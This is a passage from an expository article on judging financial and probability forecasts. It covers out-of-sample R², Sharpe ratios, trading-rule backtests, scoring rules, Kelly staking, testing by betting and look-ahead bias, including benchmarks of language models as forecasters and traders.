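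When R² is high, the formula overstates the Sharpe ratio that a trader would measure, because $S_*^2$ is the average of the squared Sharpe ratios available in each period, and changing the size of the position adds some volatility. The difference is negligible in the monthly example. But *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (Li and Wang, 2023) reports an annual out-of-sample R² of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.58, a 55% improvement over buying and holding. Those figures match the formula with $S = 0.374$. If the predictable part of returns follows a normal distribution, the strategy's Sharpe ratio over a long record would be only about 0.47.

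The derivation also assumes that the shocks have constant variance and that the investor can borrow and sell short without limit. It further assumes that the investor knows $\mu$ and $x_t$ exactly, which is the assumption that fails most often.

### Forecasts of the wrong size

Suppose that monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, that their predictable part has one of 0.5%, and that $\mu$ is zero. The perfect forecast $x_t$ has an R² of $0.25/25 = 1\%$. Now multiply every forecast by ten. The error becomes $\varepsilon_{t+1} - 9x_t$, and its mean square is $24.75 + 81 \times 0.25 = 45$, so

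$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{45}{25} = -80\%.$$

A trader whose position is proportional to the forecast now holds ten times as much, so the average profit and its standard deviation are both ten times as large, and the Sharpe ratio remains about 0.34 a year. With an R² of −80%, the Campbell-Thompson formula would give a negative squared Sharpe ratio, which is impossible. In general, multiplying the perfect forecast by $c$ turns its R² into $c(2-c)R^2$, so a forecast twice the right size has an R² of zero.

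This does not make R² useless, because it measures something else that investors care about. Take an investor who accepts each forecast $f$ at face value and puts $f/(\gamma\sigma^2)$ of the capital into the asset, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of returns. Expected returns are small compared with volatility, so the average return minus $\gamma/2$ times its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sigma^2}\left(\overline{fr} - \tfrac{1}{2}\overline{f^2}\right) = \frac{R^2_{\text{OOS}}}{2\gamma},$$

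with zero as the benchmark forecast. The step to the right-hand side uses the expansion of the mean squared error from the previous section. At a risk aversion of three, the perfect forecast is worth 0.17% of capital a month to this investor. Following the tenfold forecast is as bad as losing 13% a month for certain. Out-of-sample R² thus measures the value of a forecast to someone who bets exactly as much as it implies, while the Sharpe ratio measures its value to someone who can adjust the size of the bets.

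### What estimating the coefficient costs

Forecasters usually estimate the size of the effect by regressing past returns on a predictor, such as the dividend-price ratio. Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, calculated what this does to R². As in Elliott and Timmermann's formula, each coefficient estimated from $t$ months of data adds about $\sigma^2/t$ to the expected squared error of the next forecast. The historical-average benchmark also has to estimate the average return, so only the error in the slope counts against the regression. This leaves

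$$E\left[R^2_{\text{OOS}}\right] \approx R^2 - \frac{1}{t}.$$

With 20 years of data, $1/t$ is 0.42%, so a predictor with a true R² of 0.3% has an expected score of about −0.12%, compared with −0.42% for a predictor with no value. Campbell and Thompson had already observed that a score of zero is therefore weak evidence of predictability. In an early draft, they also showed that a genuine predictor with a stable coefficient is quite likely to score badly for a long time.

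Average profit suffers much less, because the error in the slope is unrelated to next month's shock. The trader sometimes bets too much, sometimes too little and sometimes in the wrong direction, but these mistakes average out. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, found that using an estimated slope leaves the expected out-of-sample profit unchanged and raises its variance. For one asset, one signal and a small R², their formula for the Sharpe ratio per period is approximately

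$$\sqrt{R^2}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{R^2+1/t}}.$$

The first factor is the Sharpe ratio of a trader who knows the true slope, and the second is the penalty for estimating it. From the regressions on past data, Guo and Wachter estimate that typical stock-market predictors have a true monthly R² of about 0.14%. With 500 months of data, estimating the slope lowers the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.13 to 0.08. The expected out-of-sample R² is then −0.06%, so the forecast would fail the usual accuracy test even though the trader would keep nearly two thirds of the Sharpe ratio.

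If the slope comes from theory, the penalty of $1/t$ disappears. Guo and Wachter took the slopes for eight predictors from valuation models and theories of option prices, and the median out-of-sample R² rose from −0.29% to 0.45%.

### Portfolios without a numerical forecast

Guo and Wachter therefore proposed to test predictors with portfolios that need no forecast of the size of the return. Each month they build a position in the US stock market in three steps:

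1. They subtract the predictor's average up to that point from its current value. The result is the raw position, which is positive when the predictor is above its past average and negative when it is below.
2. They reverse the position if trading on the predictor in this way would have lost money so far.
3. They scale the position to a volatility of 5% a month, based on the strategy's past returns, and cap it at three times the capital, long or short.

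Guo and Wachter applied the method to 46 published predictors that Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) collected in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*. The predictors include valuation ratios, interest rates, inflation and measures of investor sentiment. The data run to 2024, and testing starts in 1926 or 20 years after a predictor's data begin, whichever is later. The median out-of-sample R² was −0.25%. The portfolios nonetheless had an average alpha of 16.1 basis points a month before trading costs, with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 4.57. Values above about 2 are conventionally considered significant. From 1946 on, the average alpha was 11.2 basis points, with a t-statistic of 4.40.

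The evidence is much stronger for the group than for any one predictor. Of the 46 alphas, 31 were positive, but only six had a t-statistic above 2. For a portfolio that hits its volatility target, 16.1 basis points a month corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of only about 0.11. Alpha and R² ranked the predictors differently, and their correlation was about 0.2. The variance risk premium, which compares the volatility implied by option prices with actual volatility, had an R² of −19.5% because its early slope estimates were far off, but its portfolio lost only 11 basis points a month. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou also found profits despite a negative R², using far more complex models.

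Guo and Wachter simulated 1,000 histories of the market and the 46 predictors to test how well each score detects genuine predictors. In one version the predictors had no value, and in the other they were about as strong as the real ones appear to be.

| Simulated predictors | Average out-of-sample R² (%), median | 5th to 95th percentile | Average alpha (% a month), median | 5th to 95th percentile |
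|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | −0.38 | −0.57 to −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Genuine | −0.22 | −0.68 to 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.21 |

The average R² was usually negative even when all the predictors were genuine. Worthless predictors produce an average R² above −0.09% one time in twenty. A researcher who accepted predictability only above that threshold would miss it in more than half of the histories where it was genuine. Guo and Wachter report that the average alpha, under the same one-in-twenty rule, detects genuine predictability close to 95% of the time. That figure fits a second set of simulations, which have changing volatility and coefficients estimated from the data. The ranges in the table imply roughly 85%.

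In the simulations, the median average R² turned positive with five times as much data, which for a series starting in 1926 means about five centuries of data.

The alphas did not last, however. The average alpha was 31.5 basis points a month in the years before each original study's data began, 20.1 during the period the study covered, and 0.7 afterwards, with a t-statistic of 0.16. The alphas from the earlier years are better evidence of a real pattern than those from the study period, because researchers select predictors that worked in their own data. Guo and Wachter infer that the patterns were real and that traders competed the profits away once the papers were out. They advise investors not to trade on published predictors.

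### Two verdicts on the same 46 predictors

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov had reached a much more negative conclusion about these predictors. Their 2024 paper extends the work of Welch and Goyal (2008), who found in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* that the predictors known at the time would not have helped an investor time the market profitably. The 2024 paper adds 29 newer variables to the original 17. More than a third of the new ones were no longer statistically significant even on the data used to fit them, and half of the rest performed poorly out of sample.

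Goyal and colleagues also tested four trading strategies in a 2021 version of the paper, according to CXO Advisory, an investment research firm. One buys the market when the predictor is above its historical median and sells it short otherwise. Another stays invested unless the predictor is below its 25th percentile. UCLA Anderson Review, a business-school publication, reports that only five of the 46 variables were statistically significant on the extended data, and that no strategy using any of those five significantly outperformed buying and holding the market.

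Guo and Wachter attribute the disagreement to the benchmark. Goyal and colleagues asked whether a strategy earned more than the market, while Guo and Wachter asked whether it had alpha. Suppose that the market's excess return averages 0.9% in months when a predictor is high and 0.3% when it is low, and that each happens half the time. The monthly averages for three investors are then:

| Position in the market | Predictor high | Predictor low | Average excess return |
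|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 1 | 1 | 0.60% |
| Long or short | 1 | −1 | 0.30% |
| Tilted | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75% |

The long-short strategy earns half as much as the market, so it fails a comparison of raw returns. But its average position in the market is zero, so its beta is close to zero and nearly all of the 0.30% is alpha. The tilted investor holds the market plus half of the long-short strategy. If monthly volatility is 5%, the tilt raises the annual Sharpe ratio from about 0.42 to 0.46.

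The raw comparison suits an investor who is deciding whether to sell an index fund and follow a timing strategy instead. It is a poor test of the forecast because the long-short rule gives up the market's average return by design. Alpha better measures whether the predictor adds anything for someone who already holds the market. In Guo and Wachter's data, an investor with a risk aversion of three who divided money between the market and Treasury bills was as well off as with a guaranteed return of 0.25% a month. Adding an equal mix of all the predictor portfolios raised this to 0.37%, about the same gain as raising the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.42 to 0.52. These figures, like the alphas, include the years before publication and leave out trading costs.

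### Errors across several assets

With many assets, a more accurate forecast can lower the Sharpe ratio. *Lost in Translation* (Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke, 2024) controlled forecast accuracy by mixing the average return of past months with a small share, from 0 to 10%, of the actual next return. For an investor timing the US market, a higher share raised the Sharpe ratio. For an investor who used the forecasts to choose mean-variance portfolios of US industries, the Sharpe ratio rose at first and then fell or fluctuated as the share increased. Average returns went up, but the portfolios took extreme positions and became much more volatile.

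An error's effect on a portfolio depends on how the assets move together. Suppose two shares each have a monthly volatility of 5% and their correlation is 0.9. One forecaster is 0.5 points too high on both, while another is 0.5 points too high on the first and 0.5 points too low on the second, so both have an RMSE of 0.5. The first forecaster's errors lead an investor with a risk aversion of three to overinvest in each share by about a third of their capital. The second forecaster's errors add a long position of 6.7 times capital in the first share and an equal short position in the second, because the shares seem to be close substitutes with different expected returns.

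For a mean-variance investor, the cost of a set of errors $e$ (a list with one error per asset) is

$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\, e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e,$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the returns. The second forecaster's errors cost 19 times as much as the first's. If all assets have the same variance and no correlation, the expression is proportional to the sum of squared errors, and ranking forecasts by cost is the same as ranking them by RMSE.

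In a later *Journal of Forecasting* article, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke derived a risk-adjusted error measure for several assets and showed that RMSE is a special case of it under restrictive assumptions. They used simulations and real data to examine how much each assumption weakens the link between measured accuracy and the shortfall from the best attainable Sharpe ratio. They report that ordinary squared-error measures often have a weak or even negative correlation with the Sharpe ratios of the resulting portfolios.

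Adjusting for risk requires estimating $\Sigma$, and the estimate can be poor. In simulations with 500 assets, Jacquier and colleagues found that portfolios based on an estimated covariance matrix had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of almost zero when the record had fewer periods than assets. With longer records, these portfolios did at least as well as those based on the true matrix.

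## How the trading rule decides what a profit test rewards

A profitability test is always a joint test of a forecast and a trading rule, so researchers who test the same forecast with different rules can reach opposite verdicts without anyone making a mistake. Granger and Machina (2006) argue more generally in *Forecasting and Decision Theory* that the evaluation of a forecast depends on the preferences, opportunities and constraints of the person who uses it, and in a backtest the trading rule represents that person.

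### Five common rules

One common rule uses limit orders, which are instructions to buy only at or below a stated price, or to sell only at or above one. The trader takes that price from a quantile of the forecast. The 90% quantile, for example, is the level the forecaster expects the market price to stay below nine times out of ten.

| Rule | What the trader does | What matters in the forecast | Changes that leave the trades the same |
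|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Buys one unit if the forecast return is positive, sells one short if it is negative | Direction | Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number |
| Threshold | Trades only if the forecast return is larger than, say, 0.5% | Direction, and whether the size passes the threshold | Any change that does not cross the threshold |
| Proportional | Holds an amount proportional to the forecast return | Direction and size | None |
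| Ranking | Buys the assets with the highest forecasts and sells short those with the lowest | Order of the assets | Adding the same amount to every forecast |
| Limit order at a quantile | Offers to buy or sell at a price from the forecast distribution | The chosen quantiles | Any change to the rest of the distribution |

Two invented forecasters, M and N, show how much the choice can matter. All figures are in percent.

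| Day | Realised return | Forecast M | Forecast N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

M gets the direction right every day but always forecasts a small move. N gets the direction right on the two large moves and wrong on the two small ones. The sign rule earns 3.9% with M and 2.1% with N. A rule that trades only on forecasts above 0.5% in size never trades with M, so it earns nothing, while it earns 3.0% with N. A proportional rule that holds one unit for each 1% of forecast return earns 0.78% with M and 3.73% with N. But N's daily profits vary so much under the proportional rule that M's Sharpe ratio is about twice as high.

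### The probability at which to act

Granger and Pesaran (1996), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, proposed judging forecasts by the average value the decision maker actually gets from them. Their later paper, *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, illustrates this with a decision involving two possible states of the world and two possible actions.

McDonald, Thamotheram and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Economic Value of Probabilistic Forecasts in the Presence of an Inflation Target*, work through a case of this kind. A central bank has to decide whether to warn the public that inflation will exceed its target. A warning costs society an amount $C$ whether or not inflation exceeds the target, because firms and households adjust to it. If the bank stays silent and inflation does exceed the target, society loses a larger amount $L$. With a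 probability $p$ of high inflation, silence has an expected cost of $pL$, so the bank should issue the warning if

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The same rule applies to weather forecasts. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent. A forecast user should take that precaution whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds 10%.

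The ratio of the cost of a precaution to the loss it prevents determines the probability at which to take it, so users with different ratios act at different probabilities. Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, describe a coastal town with a storm forecast. A fisherman stays ashore if the probability of a storm is above 0.25, because he could lose his boat in a storm. A restaurant owner sends staff home only if it is above 0.75. If the forecaster lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.3, neither of them changes plans, so the revision makes no difference to them even if it is an improvement.

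The value of a better forecast varies in the same way. McDonald and colleagues compared the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, and a set of model forecasts for New Zealand, with those of a simple model that uses only past inflation. The Bank's forecasts and the New Zealand models scored much better on RMSE and on a standard score for probability forecasts. Their economic advantage over the simple model ranged from zero to just over 60%, depending on the ratio of $C$ to $L$. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* uses the same cost-loss model to study how the benefit of weather forecasts varies between users. Richardson notes that the model assumes a user who cares only about long-run average expense.

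The two-action case also applies to a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Buying the contract costs its price $q$ whether or not the event happens, while not buying it means missing a payment of 1 if the event happens. So $C = q$ and $L = 1$, and a trader who ignores risk should buy if $p > q$. If each trade also costs $k$, the trader should follow the threshold rule, which is to buy the contract only if $p > q + k$, buy the opposite contract only if $p < q - k$, and otherwise not trade.

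Shares are more complicated because their gains and losses vary in size. Buying is profitable on average only when the probability of a rise exceeds the break-even hit rate described earlier, which is 2/3 if the average fall is twice the average rise. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (2011) therefore argues for scoring directional forecasts with loss functions that count the size of the realised moves as well as their sign.

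Granger and Pesaran also found a link between the market-timing tests used in finance and the Kuipers score used in meteorology. For price forecasts, the Kuipers score is the share of rises correctly predicted minus the share of falls wrongly predicted as rises. The numerator of the Pesaran-Timmermann statistic, $\hat P - \hat P_*$, equals this score times $2\hat P_y(1-\hat P_y)$. In the earlier example with 60 rises in 100 days, a forecaster with 80 predicted rises and a hit rate of 66% correctly predicted 53 of the 60 rises and wrongly predicted rises on 27 of the 40 days with falls. The Kuipers score is $0.883 - 0.675 \approx 0.21$, and multiplying it by 0.48 gives the excess hit rate of 10 points. Like the hit rate, both measures ignore the size of the moves.

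### When profit is a proper scoring rule

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what they believe. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1, is strictly proper.

Profit from trading one contract at the price $q$ is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 when the price is 0.5 maximizes expected profit by reporting 0.6, but reporting 0.51 or 0.99 would lead to the same purchase and the same profit.

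Profit and the usual scores are related. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of the payoffs to many users, each of whom acts at a different probability threshold (reviewed by Elliott and colleagues). The score is strictly proper if every threshold has some weight. The Brier score weights them all equally.

A trader in a hypothetical market makes this concrete. The trader buys one contract when the forecast $p$ is above the price and sells one when it is below. Suppose that prices fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, whatever the outcome $y$ will be. The average profit is then

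$$\int_0^p (y-q)\,dq + \int_p^1 (q-y)\,dq = \frac12 - (p-y)^2,$$

which is one half minus the Brier score. In such a market, ranking forecasters by average profit and ranking them by Brier score would give the same order. Real prices are usually close to the true probability, so a forecaster's profit depends almost entirely on which side of the market price each forecast falls.

If the trading rule takes the action with the highest expected profit according to the forecast, a true forecast always leads to the best available action, and no false forecast can earn more on average. Other rules don't guarantee this, and a forecaster may be able to earn more by misreporting.

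### Battery orders at forecast quantiles

Researchers on electricity prices often use a rule of that other kind. In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (April 2026), Hirsch and Ziel analysed it both mathematically and with simulations. It works as follows:

1. The forecaster supplies a distribution of possible prices for each hour of the next day.
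2. The trader picks the hours with the lowest and the highest median forecast, to charge and to discharge the battery.
3. The trader chooses a level $\alpha$, say 10%. The order for the cheap hour offers to buy at any price up to the 90% quantile, and the order for the expensive hour offers to sell at any price down to the 10% quantile.
4. The auction sets the prices. If both are within the limits, the battery buys and sells at the auction prices. Otherwise it stays idle.

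Other studies let the auction accept one order without the other, and the trader then has to balance the battery in another market or on the next day. Hirsch and Ziel tied the two orders together to keep the analysis simple.

The limits decide only whether the trade happens, since the trader pays and receives the auction prices whatever the limits are. A forecaster who overstates the uncertainty sets a higher buying limit and a lower selling limit, so the auction accepts more orders. If the forecast is correct and the two prices are independent, the auction accepts both orders on $(1-\alpha)^2 = 81\%$ of days. If prices are also normally distributed and the forecaster doubles the standard deviation, this rises to 99%.

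The additional trades are worse than the others on average, because they happen when the cheap hour turns out unusually expensive or the expensive hour unusually cheap. They still raise total profit if most of them make money. In one set of simulations, Hirsch and Ziel drew prices from normal distributions and multiplied the true standard deviation by various factors to get the forecast. Overstating the uncertainty raised profit when the two hours had average prices of 50 and 100 and a standard deviation of 10. With a smaller gap between the hours and more volatile prices, overstating it at low values of $\alpha$ lowered profit. The formula for expected profit, with $\alpha$ at 10%, independent prices and no energy losses, gives these values in euros per MWh:

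| Average prices | Standard deviation | Forecaster halves it | Honest forecast | Forecaster doubles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 100 | 10 | 32.1 | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| 90 and 100 | 20 | 15.1 | 14.4 | 10.5 |

The honest forecast earns less than a false one in both markets. When the gap is 50 euros, almost every trade is worth making, so the best forecast is one that keeps the limits from blocking trades. When the gap is 10 euros, blocking more trades increases profit.

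This happens because of how the rule sets $\alpha$. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that a user with a cost-loss ratio of $\alpha$ can base the decision on the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile instead of on a probability. For example, someone with a ratio of 10% should take precautions against rain if the 90% quantile of the rainfall forecast is above zero. The user's costs determine the quantile in that case, but in the battery rule the trader picks $\alpha$ without considering the trade's expected profit.

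The rule also ignores that prices in different hours tend to rise and fall together. Suppose $\alpha = 30\%$ and the average prices are 90 and 100 euros. If the two prices are independent, the auction accepts both orders on 49% of days. If they always move together by the same amount, the gap is 10 euros every day, but the auction accepts both orders on only 40% of days. On the other 60%, the rule misses a certain gain of 10 euros, before energy losses. In another simulation, Hirsch and Ziel raised the correlation between the hours from 0 to 0.4 and 0.8, and both the acceptance rate and the profit fell.

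These flaws did not overturn the ranking by total profit when Hirsch and Ziel applied the quantile rule to real German prices. They fitted seven forecasting models, mostly on data from 2015 to 2018, and tested them up to the end of 2023. The simplest model drew random days from the past, and it earned the least. Three versions of a regression that predicts the whole distribution of prices had the best statistical scores and the highest total profits. But the models differed greatly in accuracy, with an MAE of 14.7 euros for the regression and 69.8 for the random draws. The rule would be more likely to mislead in a choice between similar models that differ mainly in how much uncertainty their forecasts include.

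Changing the trader's aim reordered the models more. Hirsch and Ziel also simulated traders who chose trades to improve the average result on bad days. The more cautious of these traders earned the highest profits with LEAR, the linear regression that starts with many inputs, when its past errors were used to represent uncertainty. But their results fell below the level this model predicted for a bad day up to 23 percentage points more often than they should have. The random draws from the past produced surprisingly high Sharpe ratios because they led to very cautious bids. Letting the trader place many orders a day instead of one pair helped the random draws in particular, since a trader can spread risk over several hours even with a poor forecast.

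### Different forecasts, identical trades

Hirsch and Ziel also examined a better-designed rule, under which the trader uses the full forecast to choose the trade with the best expected result. They proved that profit is still not a strictly proper score in that case, because very different forecasts can lead to the same trades. A day of four hours is enough to show this:

| Hour | Actual price | False forecast |
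|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 90 |
| 3 | 80 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |

A battery that can fully charge or discharge in one hour buys in hour 1 and sells in hour 4, and earns 80 euros per MWh before energy losses. The operator earns the same with the false forecast as with a perfect one, although the false forecast has an RMSE of 35. The forecast prices in hours 2 and 3 could be anything between 20 and 100 without changing the profit.

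Now suppose the battery needs two hours to fill and two to empty. With a perfect forecast, the operator buys in hours 1 and 2 and sells in hours 3 and 4, for a profit of 60. With the false forecast, the operator buys in hours 1 and 3 and sells in hours 2 and 4, for a profit of 20. A company that chose its forecasting model by the fast battery's profit would not discover this problem until it used a slower battery.

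Errors about risk can cancel out in the same way. Suppose the prices in the buying and selling hours each have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the gap between them is 20. A forecaster who doubles both standard deviations to 40 but puts the correlation at 0.875 also gets 20 for the gap. A cautious operator who looks only at that pair of hours would make the same decision with either set of figures.

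Hirsch and Ziel conclude that backtest profit can matter for a decision but is generally unsuitable as the only criterion for selecting a model of the full price distribution. Profit is most defensible as the criterion for a firm with one decision that will not change, while a firm whose power plants and batteries change over time needs a forecast that is good in general. Hirsch and Ziel add that profit partly hides skill in staying out of the market, because a day without a trade adds nothing to the total even when the forecast prevented a loss.

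### Forecasts of 0.45 and 0.9

The disagreement between profit and accuracy is easiest to see with one contract. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models estimate the probabilities of future events. The events are listed on Kalshi, an American prediction market, so each estimate can be compared with a market price. To measure profit, the benchmark simulates a trader who bets one dollar on every contract, choosing whichever side is underpriced according to the model's estimate.

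Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6 and a market price of 0.5. One model puts the probability at 0.45 and another at 0.9. The expected Brier scores are

$$0.6\,(0.45-1)^2 + 0.4\,(0.45)^2 = 0.2625 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6\,(0.9-1)^2 + 0.4\,(0.9)^2 = 0.33,$$

so the first model is more accurate. But 0.45 is below the price, so the trader following it bets against the event. The bet doubles the dollar with probability 0.4 and loses it with probability 0.6, for an expected return of −20%. The trader following the second model bets on the event, with an expected return of +20%. The market price itself has an expected Brier score of 0.25, better than either model's, and yet the trader who follows 0.9 makes money from it.

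Prophet Arena's rankings also changed with the measure. The results cover 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, and models current then. Among 24 entries, including the market price, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting ranked first by Brier score and sixth by average return. The older GPT-4o ranked 16th by Brier score and second by return. Every entry lost money on average. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, got back 98 cents per dollar. The margins of error were often 4 to 10 cents or more, so chance may explain much of the difference between the two rankings.

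### Kelly staking and the log score

The trader in that example stakes the same amount whether the forecast is 0.51 or 0.99. In 1956 John Kelly worked out the stakes that make a gambler's capital grow fastest in the long run. Under his rule, a trader who believes an event has probability $p$ and can trade at price $q$ stakes the fraction $(p-q)/(1-q)$ of their capital on the event if $p > q$, and $(q-p)/q$ against it if $p < q$. This has the same effect as dividing all the capital between the two sides in the proportions $p$ and $1-p$, which Yang and colleagues derive as the best choice for a trader whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

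If the event happens, the trader's capital is multiplied by $p/q$, and if it does not, by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. With a true probability $p^*$, the expected growth in the logarithm of capital is

$$p^* \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For the two models, and for a forecaster who knows the true probability, this gives:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected return on equal stakes | Kelly stake | Expected log growth per bet |
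|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2625 | −20% | 10% against | −0.025 |
| 0.6 (true) | 0.24 | +20% | 20% for | +0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | +20% | 80% for | −0.291 |

Kelly staking reverses the order of the two models again. The trader who follows the 0.9 forecast bets on the right side but stakes four times too much. After 100 such bets, this trader would typically have less than a trillionth of the starting capital left, while the trader who follows the 0.45 forecast would have about 8%. The first trader's expected capital would still grow by 16% per bet, because a tiny chance of an enormous fortune outweighs the near certainty of losing almost everything.

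The new order matches the Brier scores here because growth under Kelly staking also measures accuracy. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, and the formula above is the forecaster's expected log score minus that of the market price. The log score is strictly proper, so any forecast other than the true probability lowers a Kelly trader's expected growth. This applies if the trader can bet on either side at the price $q$ without paying fees or moving the price.

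The log score and the Brier score can disagree. Yang and colleagues give an example with an event that happens half the time and a market price of 0.5. One forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is wrong, say, once in a hundred times. Another says 2/3 three times out of four and 0 the rest of the time, and the event happens exactly as often as these forecasts imply. The first forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.17 (lower is better). With equal stakes, following the first forecaster earns an average of 98% per bet, compared with 50% for the second. With Kelly staking, a trader who follows the first forecaster bets everything every time and goes bankrupt at the first mistake, while the capital of a trader who follows the second typically grows by about 24% per bet.

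With equal stakes, a forecast therefore only has to be on the right side of the price, but with Kelly stakes it must also be close to the truth. With a fixed stake of 20% of capital, again only the side matters, so the forecast of 0.9 would earn the same as the true forecast of 0.6.

### Profit as evidence against the market price

A trader's capital can also serve as a formal statistical test of the market's prices. The statistician Glenn Shafer calls this testing by betting. It tests the hypothesis that each price equals the true probability of the event, given everything known at the time.

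If the hypothesis is true, no bet has a positive expected gain. A trader who starts with one dollar and never borrows or adds money therefore has expected capital of at most one dollar at any later time, whatever the strategy. Now let the trader stop on reaching 20 dollars, and call the probability of ever getting there $P$. The expected capital at the end is at least $20P$, because the trader has 20 dollars in those cases and never less than zero in the others. It follows that $20P \le 1$, so the probability is at most 1 in 20. The French mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939:

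$$\Pr(\text{capital ever reaches } k \text{ times the stake}) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

Multiplying a stake by twenty is therefore evidence against the market's prices at the conventional 5% level. This holds even if the trader checks the results every day, stops at will, chooses which contracts to bet on and changes the strategy in response to earlier results. In an ordinary significance test, checking every day and stopping at the first significant result would make a false positive much more likely. The inequality also does not require the bets to be independent or the returns to follow any particular distribution.

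Kelly staking suits a profit test well because, after any number of bets, the trader's capital has grown by a factor equal to the probability the forecaster gave the whole series of outcomes divided by the probability the market gave it. A forecaster who knows the probability is 0.6 when the market price implies 0.5 would typically need about 150 bets to multiply the starting capital by twenty.

The guarantee holds only if the test counts all the money put at risk. Someone who opens 20 one-dollar accounts, loses 19 of them and turns the last into 20 dollars has only broken even. The trader must also place each bet before the outcome is known, at a price somebody would really have accepted. Fees make the twentyfold gain harder to reach, so they do not weaken the evidence when a trader reaches it.

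The test also requires that bets at market prices have zero expected profit if the market is right. That is a reasonable approximation for a contract that pays out within days, but not for shares, which investors expect to yield a positive return even when the price is right, as a reward for bearing risk. A long-term investor in an index fund may multiply their money by twenty without any forecast. For shares, the test must therefore count only gains beyond what such an investor would have expected.

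A trader can fail to multiply their starting money even when the market is wrong. In the example, the market price of 0.5 is wrong, yet a trader who uses Kelly stakes based on the forecast of 0.9 goes broke. If a trader succeeds, that is evidence against the market prices, but it does not confirm the forecaster's probabilities. Someone who believed 0.9 but never staked more than 20% of their money would reach twenty dollars as quickly as someone who knew the true probability.

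## Look-ahead bias in backtests and in language models

A backtest has look-ahead bias if its simulated trades use information that no trader could have had at the time. This usually raises the reported profit, and even a small leak can make a worthless forecast look good.

Suppose daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A rule that had the sign of each day's return in advance would buy before every rise and sell short before every fall, so it would earn $|r|$ every day. The average of $|r|$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-2/\pi}$, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of

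$$\sqrt{252}\times\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{1-2/\pi}} \approx 21.$$

Most researchers who saw a Sharpe ratio of 21 would look for a mistake. Partial leaks are harder to notice. A rule that is given the sign in advance on one day in ten, and guesses on the other nine, has a hit rate of 55% and a Sharpe ratio of about 1.3, which is plausible for a good strategy. Corrections for the number of strategies tried do not catch such a leak, because it raises profit throughout the record.

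### Prices, revised figures and lists of survivors

The simplest leak comes from misaligning a table by one row. Suppose a rule buys a share if today's closing price is above yesterday's. The trader can calculate this signal only after the close, but a program that pairs it with the return in the same row counts today's rise as profit. With short sales added, this is the rule with a Sharpe ratio of 21. A milder error is to calculate the signal from the closing price and then trade at that same price, although the market has already closed. Trading at the next day's opening price avoids both errors.

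Economic data can introduce look-ahead bias because many databases list only the latest figure, under the quarter it describes. For example, a statistical office might publish its first estimate of growth from January to March at the end of April, at 0.5%, and revise it to −0.2% in the summer. A backtest using such a database could sell shares at the start of April because of the −0.2%, before the office had published any figure. Company accounts can cause the same problem because companies sometimes restate them. A database that keeps every published version with its publication date prevents this problem.

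The choice of companies can also introduce look-ahead bias. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) backtests language models trading 56 large US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The stocks were chosen from today's large companies, which favors companies that did well after the earlier test periods. An equal investment in all 56 returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. In 2022 the 56 stocks lost 12.4% and the fund lost 18.6%. In 2026, when the selection had little time to matter, the stocks slightly trailed the fund.

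Backtests on surviving companies are especially misleading for rules that buy after a fall. Suppose 100 companies report bad news, and over the next year 80 of them gain 20% while the other 20 go bankrupt. Buying all 100 loses 4% on average, but a backtest on the survivors shows a gain of 20%. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested purchases after bad news on the same 56 stocks and acknowledges that the results are optimistic for this reason.

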